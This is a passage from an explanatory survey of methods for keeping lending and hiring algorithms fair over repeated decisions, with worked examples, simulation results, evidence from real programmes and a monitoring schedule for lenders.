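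The results were worse when the transitions had to be estimated from a history of decisions, which was simulated using 5,278 records from the COMPAS data. The resulting policy had an equal opportunity gap of 7 percentage points in the stable state, although the target was 1. Collecting new data and updating the policy over ten further rounds reduced the gap to about 1 point. But this required the retraining that a fixed policy was meant to avoid, and in lending each update could take years because borrowers need time to repay.

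### Recourse as another lever

Recourse is another way to move the stable state, besides changing who gets a loan. It means telling refused applicants what they could change to be approved, or helping them change it. Researchers usually study recourse as advice to one person facing a fixed predictor, but Rateike and colleagues note that a policymaker could also use it to change the transition probabilities of a whole population.

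In the example, the lender could approve half of the low scorers in both groups and offer debt advice to those it refuses in group 1. If the advice moved 20% of those refused to a high score, 30% of all low scorers in group 1 would move up each round, and the group would settle at 75%. The lender would not need different approval rates, but it would still treat the groups differently by offering advice to only one. It would have to know how many people act on the advice and whether their ability to repay really improves.

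### Equalising what each group gains

Lear and Zhang constrain the total change in people's qualifications over all rounds. Their measure, qualification gain parity, requires that the average gain be the same whichever group people are assigned to in the causal model. Equal gains alone leave existing gaps in place, so Lear and Zhang also offer a version that adds the initial difference to the measure.

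They also use two imaginary policies to split a difference in gains into three parts. One refuses everyone a loan. Under the other, people move between states as they do under the real policy, but gain only what they would have gained in each state without a loan.

Suppose a loan adds 10 points to a person's score. Without a loan, a member of group 0 gains 2 points per round in a low score band and 5 in a high one, while a member of group 1 gains 1 point per round in the low band. The lender approves the group 0 member in both rounds, and the first loan lifts that person into the high band. The lender approves the group 1 member only in round two.

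| Source of the gain over two rounds | Group 0 | Group 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of the loans | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Delayed effect of reaching a better band | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| What they would gain with no lending | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 27 | 12 | 15 |

The lender could remove the direct difference of 10 points by lending to both people equally often. The other 2 points would exist even if the lender made no loans, so it could offset them only by giving group 1 larger gains elsewhere.

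The direct part is related to benefit fairness, which requires that people who would gain equally from a loan have the same chance of getting one. If the possible gains have the same distribution in both groups over all the rounds, benefit fairness removes the direct difference. Otherwise, achieving benefit fairness can conflict with removing that difference.

In lending simulations based on data from Home Credit and Lending Club, Lear and Zhang's method produced smaller differences in gains than three earlier methods. Adding a penalty for violating benefit fairness tended to reduce the lender's profit. Training changed the direct part much more than the delayed part, so a policy may look fairer mainly because its immediate effects have become more equal.

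### Counterfactual fairness in every round

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing*, require that at each decision, the policy give a person the same chance of each action as it would if they belonged to another group, assuming the same past actions in both cases. As with a single round of decisions, removing group membership from the inputs is not enough to meet this requirement.

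The lender therefore has to reconstruct the twin's state round by round. Suppose the average score is 640 in group 0 and 600 in group 1. Dana, in group 1, has a score of 630, which is 30 points above the group's average, so Dana's twin in group 0 has a score of 670. A loan is expected to add 20 points in group 0 and 10 in group 1. Dana gets one and reaches 645, 5 points more than expected. Wang and colleagues assume that these 5 extra points are simply added to the expected score and are the same for the twin, who therefore reaches 670 + 20 + 5 = 695.

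The policy takes both scores, 645 and 695, as its input. The twin would produce the same pair, so the decision cannot depend on which score is real. Wang and colleagues prove that, if the transitions do not change over time, the best such policy needs only the latest pair. The lender still has to store each round's pair to calculate the next one.

The gap between Dana and her twin grew from 40 points to 50 in this example, although the lender treated them identically.

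Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, replace the added surprise with a rank that Dana and her twin share. If Dana's new score is at the 70th percentile among people in group 1 with her previous score and decision, her twin's is at the 70th percentile among people in group 0 with the twin's previous score and the same decision. This assumption is weaker, but it amounts to setting ρ = 1 in Silva's counterexample, and no dataset can confirm that value.

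Both methods grew out of PowerED, a trial that used reinforcement learning to allocate support to patients at risk of opioid misuse. Each week, the system assigned patients a short automated call, a longer one or a live call with a counsellor. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions for cultural reasons, which could lead such a system to give them less counselling.

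Zhang, Zeng and colleagues applied several methods to 12 weeks of records from 207 patients. The table shows how often each policy would have chosen a different action for a patient and their estimated twin.

| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the group attribute | 45% | 46% | 66% | 35% |
| Leaves it out | 17% | 17% | 6% | 13% |
| Assumes an added surprise | 14% | 18% | 7% | 10% |
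| Assumes a constant rank | 11% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

When the attribute was sex, leaving it out worked at least as well as reconstructing the twin. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that sex may have little connection with the recorded pain scores, so estimation errors outweighed any benefit of reconstruction. They also calculated the twins for this table with their own method, which may favour that method. The data provide little evidence of how much fairness worsens results on the health measure, because even a policy that chose calls at random scored within about one standard deviation of the others.

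The approaches make different demands on what a lender knows:

| Approach | What it equalises | What the lender must know |
|---|---|---|
| Path-specific constraint (Hu and Zhang) | Approval rates in a chosen later round, along the chosen paths | The causal graph and how decisions change features |
| Fair stable state (Rateike and colleagues) | Any chosen group measure in the stable state | Transition probabilities, which must stay the same |
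| Recourse | The same, by changing what happens after a refusal | How many people act on the advice and really improve |
| Qualification gain parity (Lear and Zhang) | Average total gain in qualifications | How qualifications change in each group, with and without a loan |
| Counterfactually fair reinforcement learning (Wang and colleagues; Zhang, Zeng and colleagues) | Each decision for a person and their twin, given the same past decisions | The twin's state in every round, with no hidden causes of both decisions and later states |

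### The Eutopia simulation

All these methods need some account of how people change, but most ignore how decisions affect who applies. *Simulating Eutopia* includes that effect in a simulation of 12,000 men and 12,000 women, with starting wealth based on American census data. The average man starts with $13,200 more than the average woman. Each policy trains for 1,000 episodes of 200 decision steps, then continues to learn during 3,000 episodes of deployment. The paper repeats the experiment ten times with different random seeds.

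The main learning method, "performative", runs a simplified copy of the simulator to work out how a change in lending would affect later wealth and applications. A real lender would have to estimate those relationships.

The table gives the results at the end of deployment, with wealth gaps in thousands of dollars. Profit is relative to the performative lender that pursued profit alone.

| What the lender constrains | Wealth gap, ± standard deviation across seeds | Men's growth in wealth divided by women's | Profit |
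|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,181 ± 110 | 4.67 | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | 1,087 ± 332 | 3.98 | 99% |
| Wealth gap, with a fixed weight | 46.5 ± 82 | 1.05 | 65% |
| Wealth gap, with an adjustable weight | 72 ± 298 | 1.06 | 17% |

Constraining the wealth gap with a fixed weight kept the gap far smaller than constraining equal opportunity did, and earned about two-thirds of the maximum profit. The gap still more than tripled from its starting value of 13.2, but it became small relative to total wealth because both groups grew much richer on average. The growth ratio implies that women gained about $740,000 on average and men about $773,000.

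### Why the equal opportunity constraint stopped working

An adjustable weight on fairness rises while the lender violates the constraint and falls once it complies. The equal opportunity constraint allowed the approval rates of creditworthy men and women to differ by up to 10 percentage points. The lender soon met this condition, and the weight fell to its minimum within 40 episodes. From then on, the lender behaved almost as if it were maximizing profit alone.

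Equal approval rates did not produce equal lending, because men applied more often. Before counting the effect of past approvals, a group's application rate in the simulator is proportional to

max(0.5, 2 × [1 + 2 × (group's average wealth / overall average − 1)])

If men are 10% above the overall average and women 10% below it, their application rates are 2.4 and 1.6, so men apply 50% more often. At 37.5% above and below, the rates are 3.5 and 0.5, so men apply seven times as often. More applications lead to more loans, which make men richer, so they apply even more. Each approval also encourages further applications from the same group.

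Over the whole deployment, the lender approved about 65% of applications from each group, but men submitted 5.8 million and women 1.5 million. The average man received 318 loans and the average woman 80. The share of women who got a loan in each episode peaked early at around 5% to 7%, then fell to 1.8%, while the share of men rose to 12%. These disparities didn't violate the equal opportunity constraint, which applies only to people who apply for loans.

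The wealth constraint takes effect when one group falls behind, whatever the cause. Under the fixed-weight version, the lender approved 59% of men's applications and 58% of women's, and the two groups applied almost equally often. Only 1% of each group never received a loan, compared with 24% of men and 21% of women under equal opportunity.

### How far to trust the result

The gap of 46.5 comes from averaging men's and women's wealth across the ten seeds before subtracting. If men finish 200 ahead in one run and women 200 ahead in another, this method gives a gap of zero. For the adjustable-weight version, the reported gap is 72, but the average gap within individual runs is 252. *Simulating Eutopia* does not give the corresponding figure for the fixed-weight version, whose standard deviation of 82 suggests that women finished ahead in some runs.

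The results also do not show that a lender needs the performative method. Soft actor-critic, a standard method that does not model how people respond, beat the main result on both measures under the same wealth constraint, with a gap of 8 and 70% of the maximum profit. *Simulating Eutopia* sets this method aside because it settled on nearly the same score cut-off under most of the constraints, and its loans went mainly to wealthier people within each group. But the fixed-weight policy spread loans almost as unevenly within groups. The results therefore support the choice of what to constrain more strongly than they support the choice of learning method.

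Several of the simulation's assumptions make the wealth constraint look cheap for the lender and equal approval rates look harmful. Women start with less wealth than men, but default risk ranges from 5% to 25% in both groups, so lending more to women need not mean accepting riskier borrowers. Borrowers lose nothing by defaulting, so the simulation cannot produce the harm from excessive lending that Liu and colleagues studied in credit scores. Because wealthier groups apply more, even a lender that approves everyone ends with a gap of 3,263.

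The gap depends heavily on the strength of the response. When the simulation doubled both the gain from a repaid loan and the effect of approvals on later applications, the average gap under the adjustable-weight policy rose from 252 to 1,201, with a standard deviation of 1,193. The gap stayed under control in some runs but not in others. At half the original strength, the gap fell to 96.

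## Estimating the response and monitoring the gap with real data

A lender that wants to narrow a gap needs three things its ordinary records do not supply: a causal model for calculating counterfactual twins, an estimate of how strongly each group responds to the predictor, and information on whether the people it refuses would have repaid. Researchers have mostly assumed these or built them into a simulator. Each requires different data, and errors in the estimated response are especially harmful.

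### What a wrong response size does to the gap

The lookahead counterfactual fairness (LCF) predictor closes the gap only if the lender knows the step size η, which measures how strongly people respond. Write η̂ for the step size that the lender assumes, and K for the rest of the formula, ‖w⊙α‖² + γ². To close the gap in one round, the lender sets

p1 = 1/(2η̂K)

The predictor actually removes a fraction q = 2p1ηK of the gap. Substituting for p1 gives q = η/η̂, so

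gap after = (1 − η/η̂) × gap before

The table starts from a gap of 2. In the second round, the lender measures the new gap correctly but keeps the same η̂. A negative gap means the twin who was behind is now ahead.

| True response ÷ assumed response | Gap after one round | Gap after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | −4 | 8 |

If people respond twice as strongly as assumed, the gap switches direction every round but stays the same size. Any stronger response makes the gap grow.

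Being cautious has little downside. If the true response could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate, a lender that aims to remove half the gap will remove between 25% and 100% of it, without reversing it. The lender can then use the first round's result to improve the estimate. If it planned to cut the gap from 2 to 1 but the gap fell only to 1.5, people responded half as strongly as assumed.

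An error that affects only one group can be worse than one that affects both equally. Suppose the predictor is expected to raise Dana from 3 to 8 and her twin from 5 to 8. If everyone responds half as strongly as assumed, they reach 5.5 and 6.5, and the gap still shrinks, from 2 to 1. If only Dana's group responds half as strongly, she reaches 5.5 and her twin reaches 8, so the gap grows to 2.5. The lender therefore needs to estimate the response separately for each group.

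### Which data can supply which number

| What to estimate | Useful data | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a new predictor, by group | A staggered roll-out | Whether people will respond in the same way later |
| Effect of a loan on later outcomes | A comparison around the cut-off | The effect on people far from the cut-off |
| Repayment of refused applicants | Randomized approvals | Repayment of people with no chance of selection |
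| Change in the gap over time | Repeated records of the same people | What caused the change |
| A person's counterfactual twin | None of these alone | How outcomes in the two groups go together |

In a staggered roll-out, the lender introduces the new predictor at some branches first and uses the others for comparison. Suppose average savings in group 1 rise by $600 at the early branches and by $200 at the late ones. The response is the difference, $400. In group 0, savings rise by $800 and $200, so the response is $600. If the new predictor adds 0.2 points to the score for each extra $1,000 saved, the step sizes are 2 in group 1 and 3 in group 0, in thousands of dollars per point. This calculation assumes that savings at both sets of branches would otherwise have risen equally, which is easier to defend if the lender chooses the early branches at random. The calculation also fails if applicants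 can switch branches.

The lender should check repayment as well, in case the extra savings are borrowed.

Existing records can at least be used to estimate how much people would have to change. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) calculates the feasible changes that would get each refused applicant approved with the least effort. In mortgage data, refused women were systematically further from approval than refused men, even under models that satisfied standard predictive parity measures. Penalizing these differences during training cut them by more than half with modest changes in predictions. But the effort is only a calculated estimate, and the records do not show who would actually make the changes.

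Comparing applicants just above and just below the cut-off gives an estimate of how a loan affects later scores. If the lender approves everyone at 620 or above, applicants at 619 and 620 should be nearly alike except for the decision. If their later scores average 628 and 640, approval added about 12 points. This estimate provides little information about someone at 540. It is also unreliable if people who know the cut-off push their scores just past it, because those at 620 are then unusually determined or unusually good at gaming the score. A cluster of applicants at exactly 620 is a sign of this.

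A lender can learn how often people below the cut-off would repay by approving some of them at random. Suppose it approves 200 and 60% repay. The margin of error is about 7 percentage points. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the lender loses about 200 times the profit on one repaid loan. If repaying raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, the borrowers also lose 15 points each on average. Valdrighi and colleagues note that random exploration raises ethical concerns in some settings, such as bail decisions. A lender can reduce the harm by making the loans small and randomly approving only people close to the cut-off.

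Repeated records of the same people let a lender separate real change from change in who applies, and make small changes easier to detect. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 50 and the lender samples 1,000 new people from each group each round. The estimated change in the group gap then has a standard error of 3.2 points. If the lender follows the same people instead, and their individual changes have a standard deviation of 20, the standard error falls to 0.9 points. The lender has to keep following people who were refused or who stopped applying.

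We can't observe a person's counterfactual twin with any of these designs, but the lender can report how its estimate changes with ρ, the correlation in Silva's counterexample that no dataset can determine. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with means of 660 and 630 and a standard deviation of 50 in each group. The average absolute counterfactual gap is then 30 points if ρ is 1, 47 if ρ is 0.5, and 61 if ρ is 0.

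### When the lender sees only the loans it made

Lenders usually retrain on the people they approved, because only those people have repayment records. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining this way can produce a model as far from the right one as the permitted settings allow, even if nobody responds to the predictor.

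Their example has one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of applicants and 1 for the rest. Every applicant would repay a loan. The lender predicts a repayment chance of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), where θ ranges from 0 to a fixed maximum, and approves anyone whose predicted chance is at least 50%. With records for everybody, the best choice is θ = 0, which approves everyone. But a lender that starts with any positive θ approves only the people with x = 1. They all repay, so retraining on their records raises θ to its maximum. If that maximum is 5, the model predicts a 0.7% chance of repayment for each of the other 90%. The lender never collects the records that would correct this prediction, because it never lends to those people.

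The same problem can hide a gap between groups. If most of group 1 has x = −1, the lender's records will show excellent accuracy in both groups even though it refuses most of the good payers in group 1.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo propose a cautious form of retraining. For each refused applicant, the lender estimates the lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment by assuming that similar applicants have similar chances. For example, if the chance changes by at most 15 percentage points per unit of distance, and approved applicants at the edge repay half the time, a refused applicant one unit away from them has a chance between 35% and 65%. The lender then trains the model on actual outcomes for approved applicants and on a near-worst-case loss for refused ones.

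The method stays within a calculable distance of the stable model that full records would produce. Let κ be the largest error that the missing outcomes can cause in one retraining, and let r be the factor by which retraining on full records shrinks the distance to the stable model. In the long run, the distance is at most

κ / (1 − r)

With κ = 0.1 and r = 0.5, that is 0.2. Narrower ranges for refused applicants reduce κ.

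They tested the method in a simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants per round, 400 rounds and a penalty for unequal scores between groups. The average range for refused applicants narrowed to about 8 percentage points, and the method came closer to the stable model than any other method without full records. A method that reused data from earlier deployments did almost exactly as badly as training on approved applicants alone. A doubly robust estimator diverged, possibly because a strict cut-off gives some people no chance of approval, which violates the estimator's assumptions.

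The weak point is the 15-point limit, which a lender using a strict cut-off cannot learn from approved applicants. The main experiments used the correct limit, but the method still performed well when the assumed limit was up to 50% too high or too low. Valdrighi and colleagues also tried estimating the limit from a small set of randomly approved applicants. Some random approvals are therefore still useful, even with the cautious method.

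### Guarantees without a formula for the delayed effect

A lender may have records of how people fared after its past decisions but no model of how those decisions affected them. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* presents ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), an algorithm for this situation. The user picks a later outcome, such as savings after two years, sets a minimum for a group's average outcome, and chooses the highest acceptable probability of falling below that minimum.

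ELF splits the records in two. It uses one part to train a candidate model and the other to test it. The records come from the old model, so ELF reweights them to estimate what would have happened under the new one:

weighted outcome = (new probability of the recorded prediction / old probability) × recorded outcome

Suppose the old model recommended a loan for 40% of applicants of a certain kind, and the new one would for 60%. Savings later rose by $200 among those the old model recommended for a loan and by $50 among the others, an average of $110. ELF multiplies the first group's outcomes by 1.5 and the second group's by two-thirds. The average becomes $140, the increase the new model would produce.

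ELF then allows for sampling error. Suppose the new model's average outcome must be at least $110 with 90% confidence, and the weighted outcomes have a standard deviation of $400. With 400 test records, the lower confidence limit is about $114 and the model passes. With 100 records, the limit is about $88, and ELF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

The experiments used records of young people in the US foster care system. The classifier predicted whether they would have a full-time job. For both Black and White youths, the new model had to lead to later outcomes that were, on average, at least as good as under the old model. In the main setting, over 500 trials, every model that ELF returned met both conditions, while standard fairness methods always failed the condition for Black youths. With 1,000 records, ELF's accuracy was 83%, compared with more than 90% for the other methods,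 but the difference shrank as the data grew. With 4,096 records, ELF returned a model 91% of the time.

This test is much easier than it sounds. The later outcome was not in the records, and the experimenters generated it from a formula in which every favourable prediction raised a person's outcome by the same amount, with random noise added. A model could therefore meet both conditions just by making favourable predictions more often. The rival methods were also designed for different goals.

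The guarantee assumes that a given prediction has the same effect on a given person whichever model made it, and that the population has not changed since the lender collected the data. Both assumptions can fail if people respond to the new scoring rule by gaming it. For each person, the old model must also have had some chance of making any recommendation that the new one might make. A model with a strict cut-off does not meet this requirement. Setting a minimum for each group also does not limit the gap between them. If group 0 gains $500 and group 1 gains $10, both groups meet their minimum and the gap widens.

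### Evidence from admissions and unemployment programmes

Changes in admission rules offer some of the best evidence that people change their behaviour before anyone scores them. In *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital* (2024), Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté studied the US Supreme Court's 2003 ruling in Grutter v. Bollinger, which allowed public universities in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi to consider race in admissions again. They compared students in these states with students in states where the rules had not changed, and found that gaps in school achievement between white students and students from underrepresented minorities narrowed. This supports the idea that a better chance of admission can encourage students to prepare. But the ruling was widely publicised, and a quiet update to a credit score may have no such effect. The study also compares groups, so it does not measure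 counterfactual gaps.

*From the Fair Distribution of Predictions* (Zezulka and Genin, 2024) describes how to forecast a gap in employment services before deployment. For each kind of person in a group, the method averages the past outcome rates under each decision, weighted by how often the new policy would make that decision. It then averages the results over the group. For example, if 60% of women with a given profile find work after training and 40% find work without it, raising the share who get training from 20% to 50% should raise their employment rate from 44% to 50%.

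The forecast is valid under five conditions:

- The recorded outcome is the one that the person's actual decision produced.
- The records contain every common cause of decisions and outcomes.
- The new policy makes no decision that similar people in the same group never received before.
- Each programme works as well for the same kind of person as it did before.
- The mix of people does not change in response to the policy.

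The last condition excludes most of the responses that long-term fairness research studies, so the method forecasts the effect of only one round of decisions. The fourth condition can also fail, for example if training helps some people only by moving them ahead of others competing for the same jobs, in which case training everyone would achieve nothing.

Zezulka and Genin applied the method to Swiss records from 2003. In the data, 43.6% of women and 39.7% of men became long-term unemployed, a gap of 3.9 percentage points. They estimated that vocational and computer courses each cut the risk by about 11 points, while job search programmes slightly raised it. They then simulated giving programme places first to the people with the highest predicted risk and assigning each person to the best programme still open.

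| Places in programmes | Risk scores | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the records | No fairness constraint | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| As in the records | Equal opportunity | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Five times as many | No fairness constraint | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Five times as many | Equal opportunity | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The unconstrained scores were higher for women on average, so women got more places in the effective courses. The fairness constraint lowered women's scores relative to men's and gave the two groups roughly equal numbers of places, so most of the gap remained. This result depends on a high score leading to help, whereas in lending a high predicted risk leads to refusal.

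They also tested the Austrian plan to focus support on people in the middle of the risk range. The overall rate of long-term unemployment was 38.6%, the same as when the highest-risk people were helped first, but the gap was slightly larger, at 3.4 points. The results therefore did not support the claim that the Austrian plan would be more efficient.

These results come from simulations built on real records, not from a trial. The difference between 3.9 and 4.1 points is too small to rely on, since Zezulka and Genin did not account for uncertainty in the estimated effects of the programmes. The difference between 0.9 and 3.0 is more informative, but it depends on a fivefold expansion with no loss of quality.

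### What four million job applications can show

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses rare data on real decisions by a deployed system across many employers. The vendor, pymetrics, scored job applicants on how they played online games. The data cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022.

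Across all positions, the system recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants and 52.5% of those from Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. American regulators generally look more closely when the ratio falls below 0.8. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, about 11% of positions fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. These positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) explains that a tool could favour Black applicants for warehouse jobs and reject them for finance jobs, and the average would hide both patterns. A lender should likewise calculate gaps for each loan product.

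The data also show that refusals accumulate. Of people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, which is more than independent decisions would produce. This is partly because the vendor reused each person's game results for 330 days, so someone who improved in the meantime could not show it. Similarly, if lenders rely on the same credit score, an applicant refused by one may be refused by the others too, and never get the loan that would build a credit record.

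Because the algorithms always give the same output for the same input, the team could also work out what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They obtained results for 939 people on 495 models, with recommendations from at least 52 models for each person. This kind of replay changes where a person applies but keeps the person the same, so it cannot show how rejection affects later effort.

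The study also cannot show whether the gaps are growing, because its main comparisons combine all four years, most people applied only once, and about 60% of applicants had no recorded race. It has no independent measure of applicants' ability and no data on final hiring decisions. Stanford University (2026) reports that the researchers do not yet know why the tools are biased. A difference in recommendations could come from the games, the employees whose results trained each model, or earlier inequality, and each cause would need a different remedy.

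### The EU's rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must remove, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the system's later inputs, and must take measures against any such loops. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness or select job applicants generally count as high-risk.

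The duty sets no numerical limit on a gap and does not require anyone to measure counterfactual outcomes. It is also a poor fit for systems that do not continue to learn, since a lender that never updates its predictor can still widen a gap through its decisions.

Bommasani and colleagues gave August 2, 2026 as the date from which high-risk systems must comply with the Act, although the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone the rules for uses such as hiring and credit to December 2, 2027 at the latest. A company should check the amended text of the Act before relying on either date.

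### A monitoring schedule

Monitoring works best if the lender writes down its forecast first. The intervals below suit loans whose results take about two years to appear.

| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | Record the assumed response for each group, the expected gap and the range of plausible causal models. Choose the branches for a staggered roll-out and save a copy of the predictor. |
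| Every month | Count applications, approvals and withdrawals by group and by product. |
| Every quarter | Compare repayment at the same score between new and earlier applicants. Check for clusters at the cut-off. |
| At every retraining | Score the previous round's applicants with the new predictor. Update the estimates for refused people from randomized approvals. |
| After two years, then yearly | Measure the outcomes of everyone who applied in the first round, including those refused. Compare the gap with the forecast, keeping its sign. |

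Scoring earlier applicants with the new predictor separates the effect of changing the predictor from the effect of changes in the applicants. Suppose the gap in approval rates rises from 10 to 14 percentage points after retraining. If the new predictor would have produced a gap of 8 points among last year's applicants, then changing the predictor narrowed the gap by 2 points, and changes in who applied or in what they were like widened it by 6.

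Repayment at a given score helps to distinguish gaming from improvement. People who gamed their way to a score of 650 will repay less often than people who already had that score. If they improved in a way that the score measures correctly, they will repay about as often. A recession can also lower repayment, so the lender should compare applicants who raised their scores to 650 with those who already had that score over the same months. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from hiring, in which a company favours software engineers who are active on GitHub. If rejected applicants use tools that generate fake activity, activity no longer indicates skill, and a retrained model may ignore it. A master's degree that really teaches the subject should remain a useful sign.

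In the same example, people who follow the company's advice may be refused again after it retrains its predictor. König and colleagues therefore recommend advising people to change only things that cause the outcome. A lender can test its own advice by tracking how many people follow it, reapply and still get refused.

| Warning sign | Possible cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The gap changes sign | The response was stronger than assumed | Re-estimate η and reduce the difference in incentives |
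| The gap shrinks while both groups' outcomes fall | Refusals or defaults are lowering everyone's prospects | Suspend the rule and review who is losing |
| Accuracy improves while fewer people could repay | Decisions are making people less qualified | Judge the predictor by later qualifications |
| One group stops applying | Discouragement or a change in recruitment | Contact earlier applicants and count them in the gap |
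| Repayment falls among people who recently reached a score | Gaming | Give less weight to features that people can fake |
| Each retraining approves a narrower range of people | Selective labels | Approve some borderline applicants at random |
| The pooled gap is small but product gaps are large | Opposite differences cancel out | Investigate each product separately |
| People follow the advice and are refused again | The retrained model no longer rewards that change | Honour the original advice and correct it for others |
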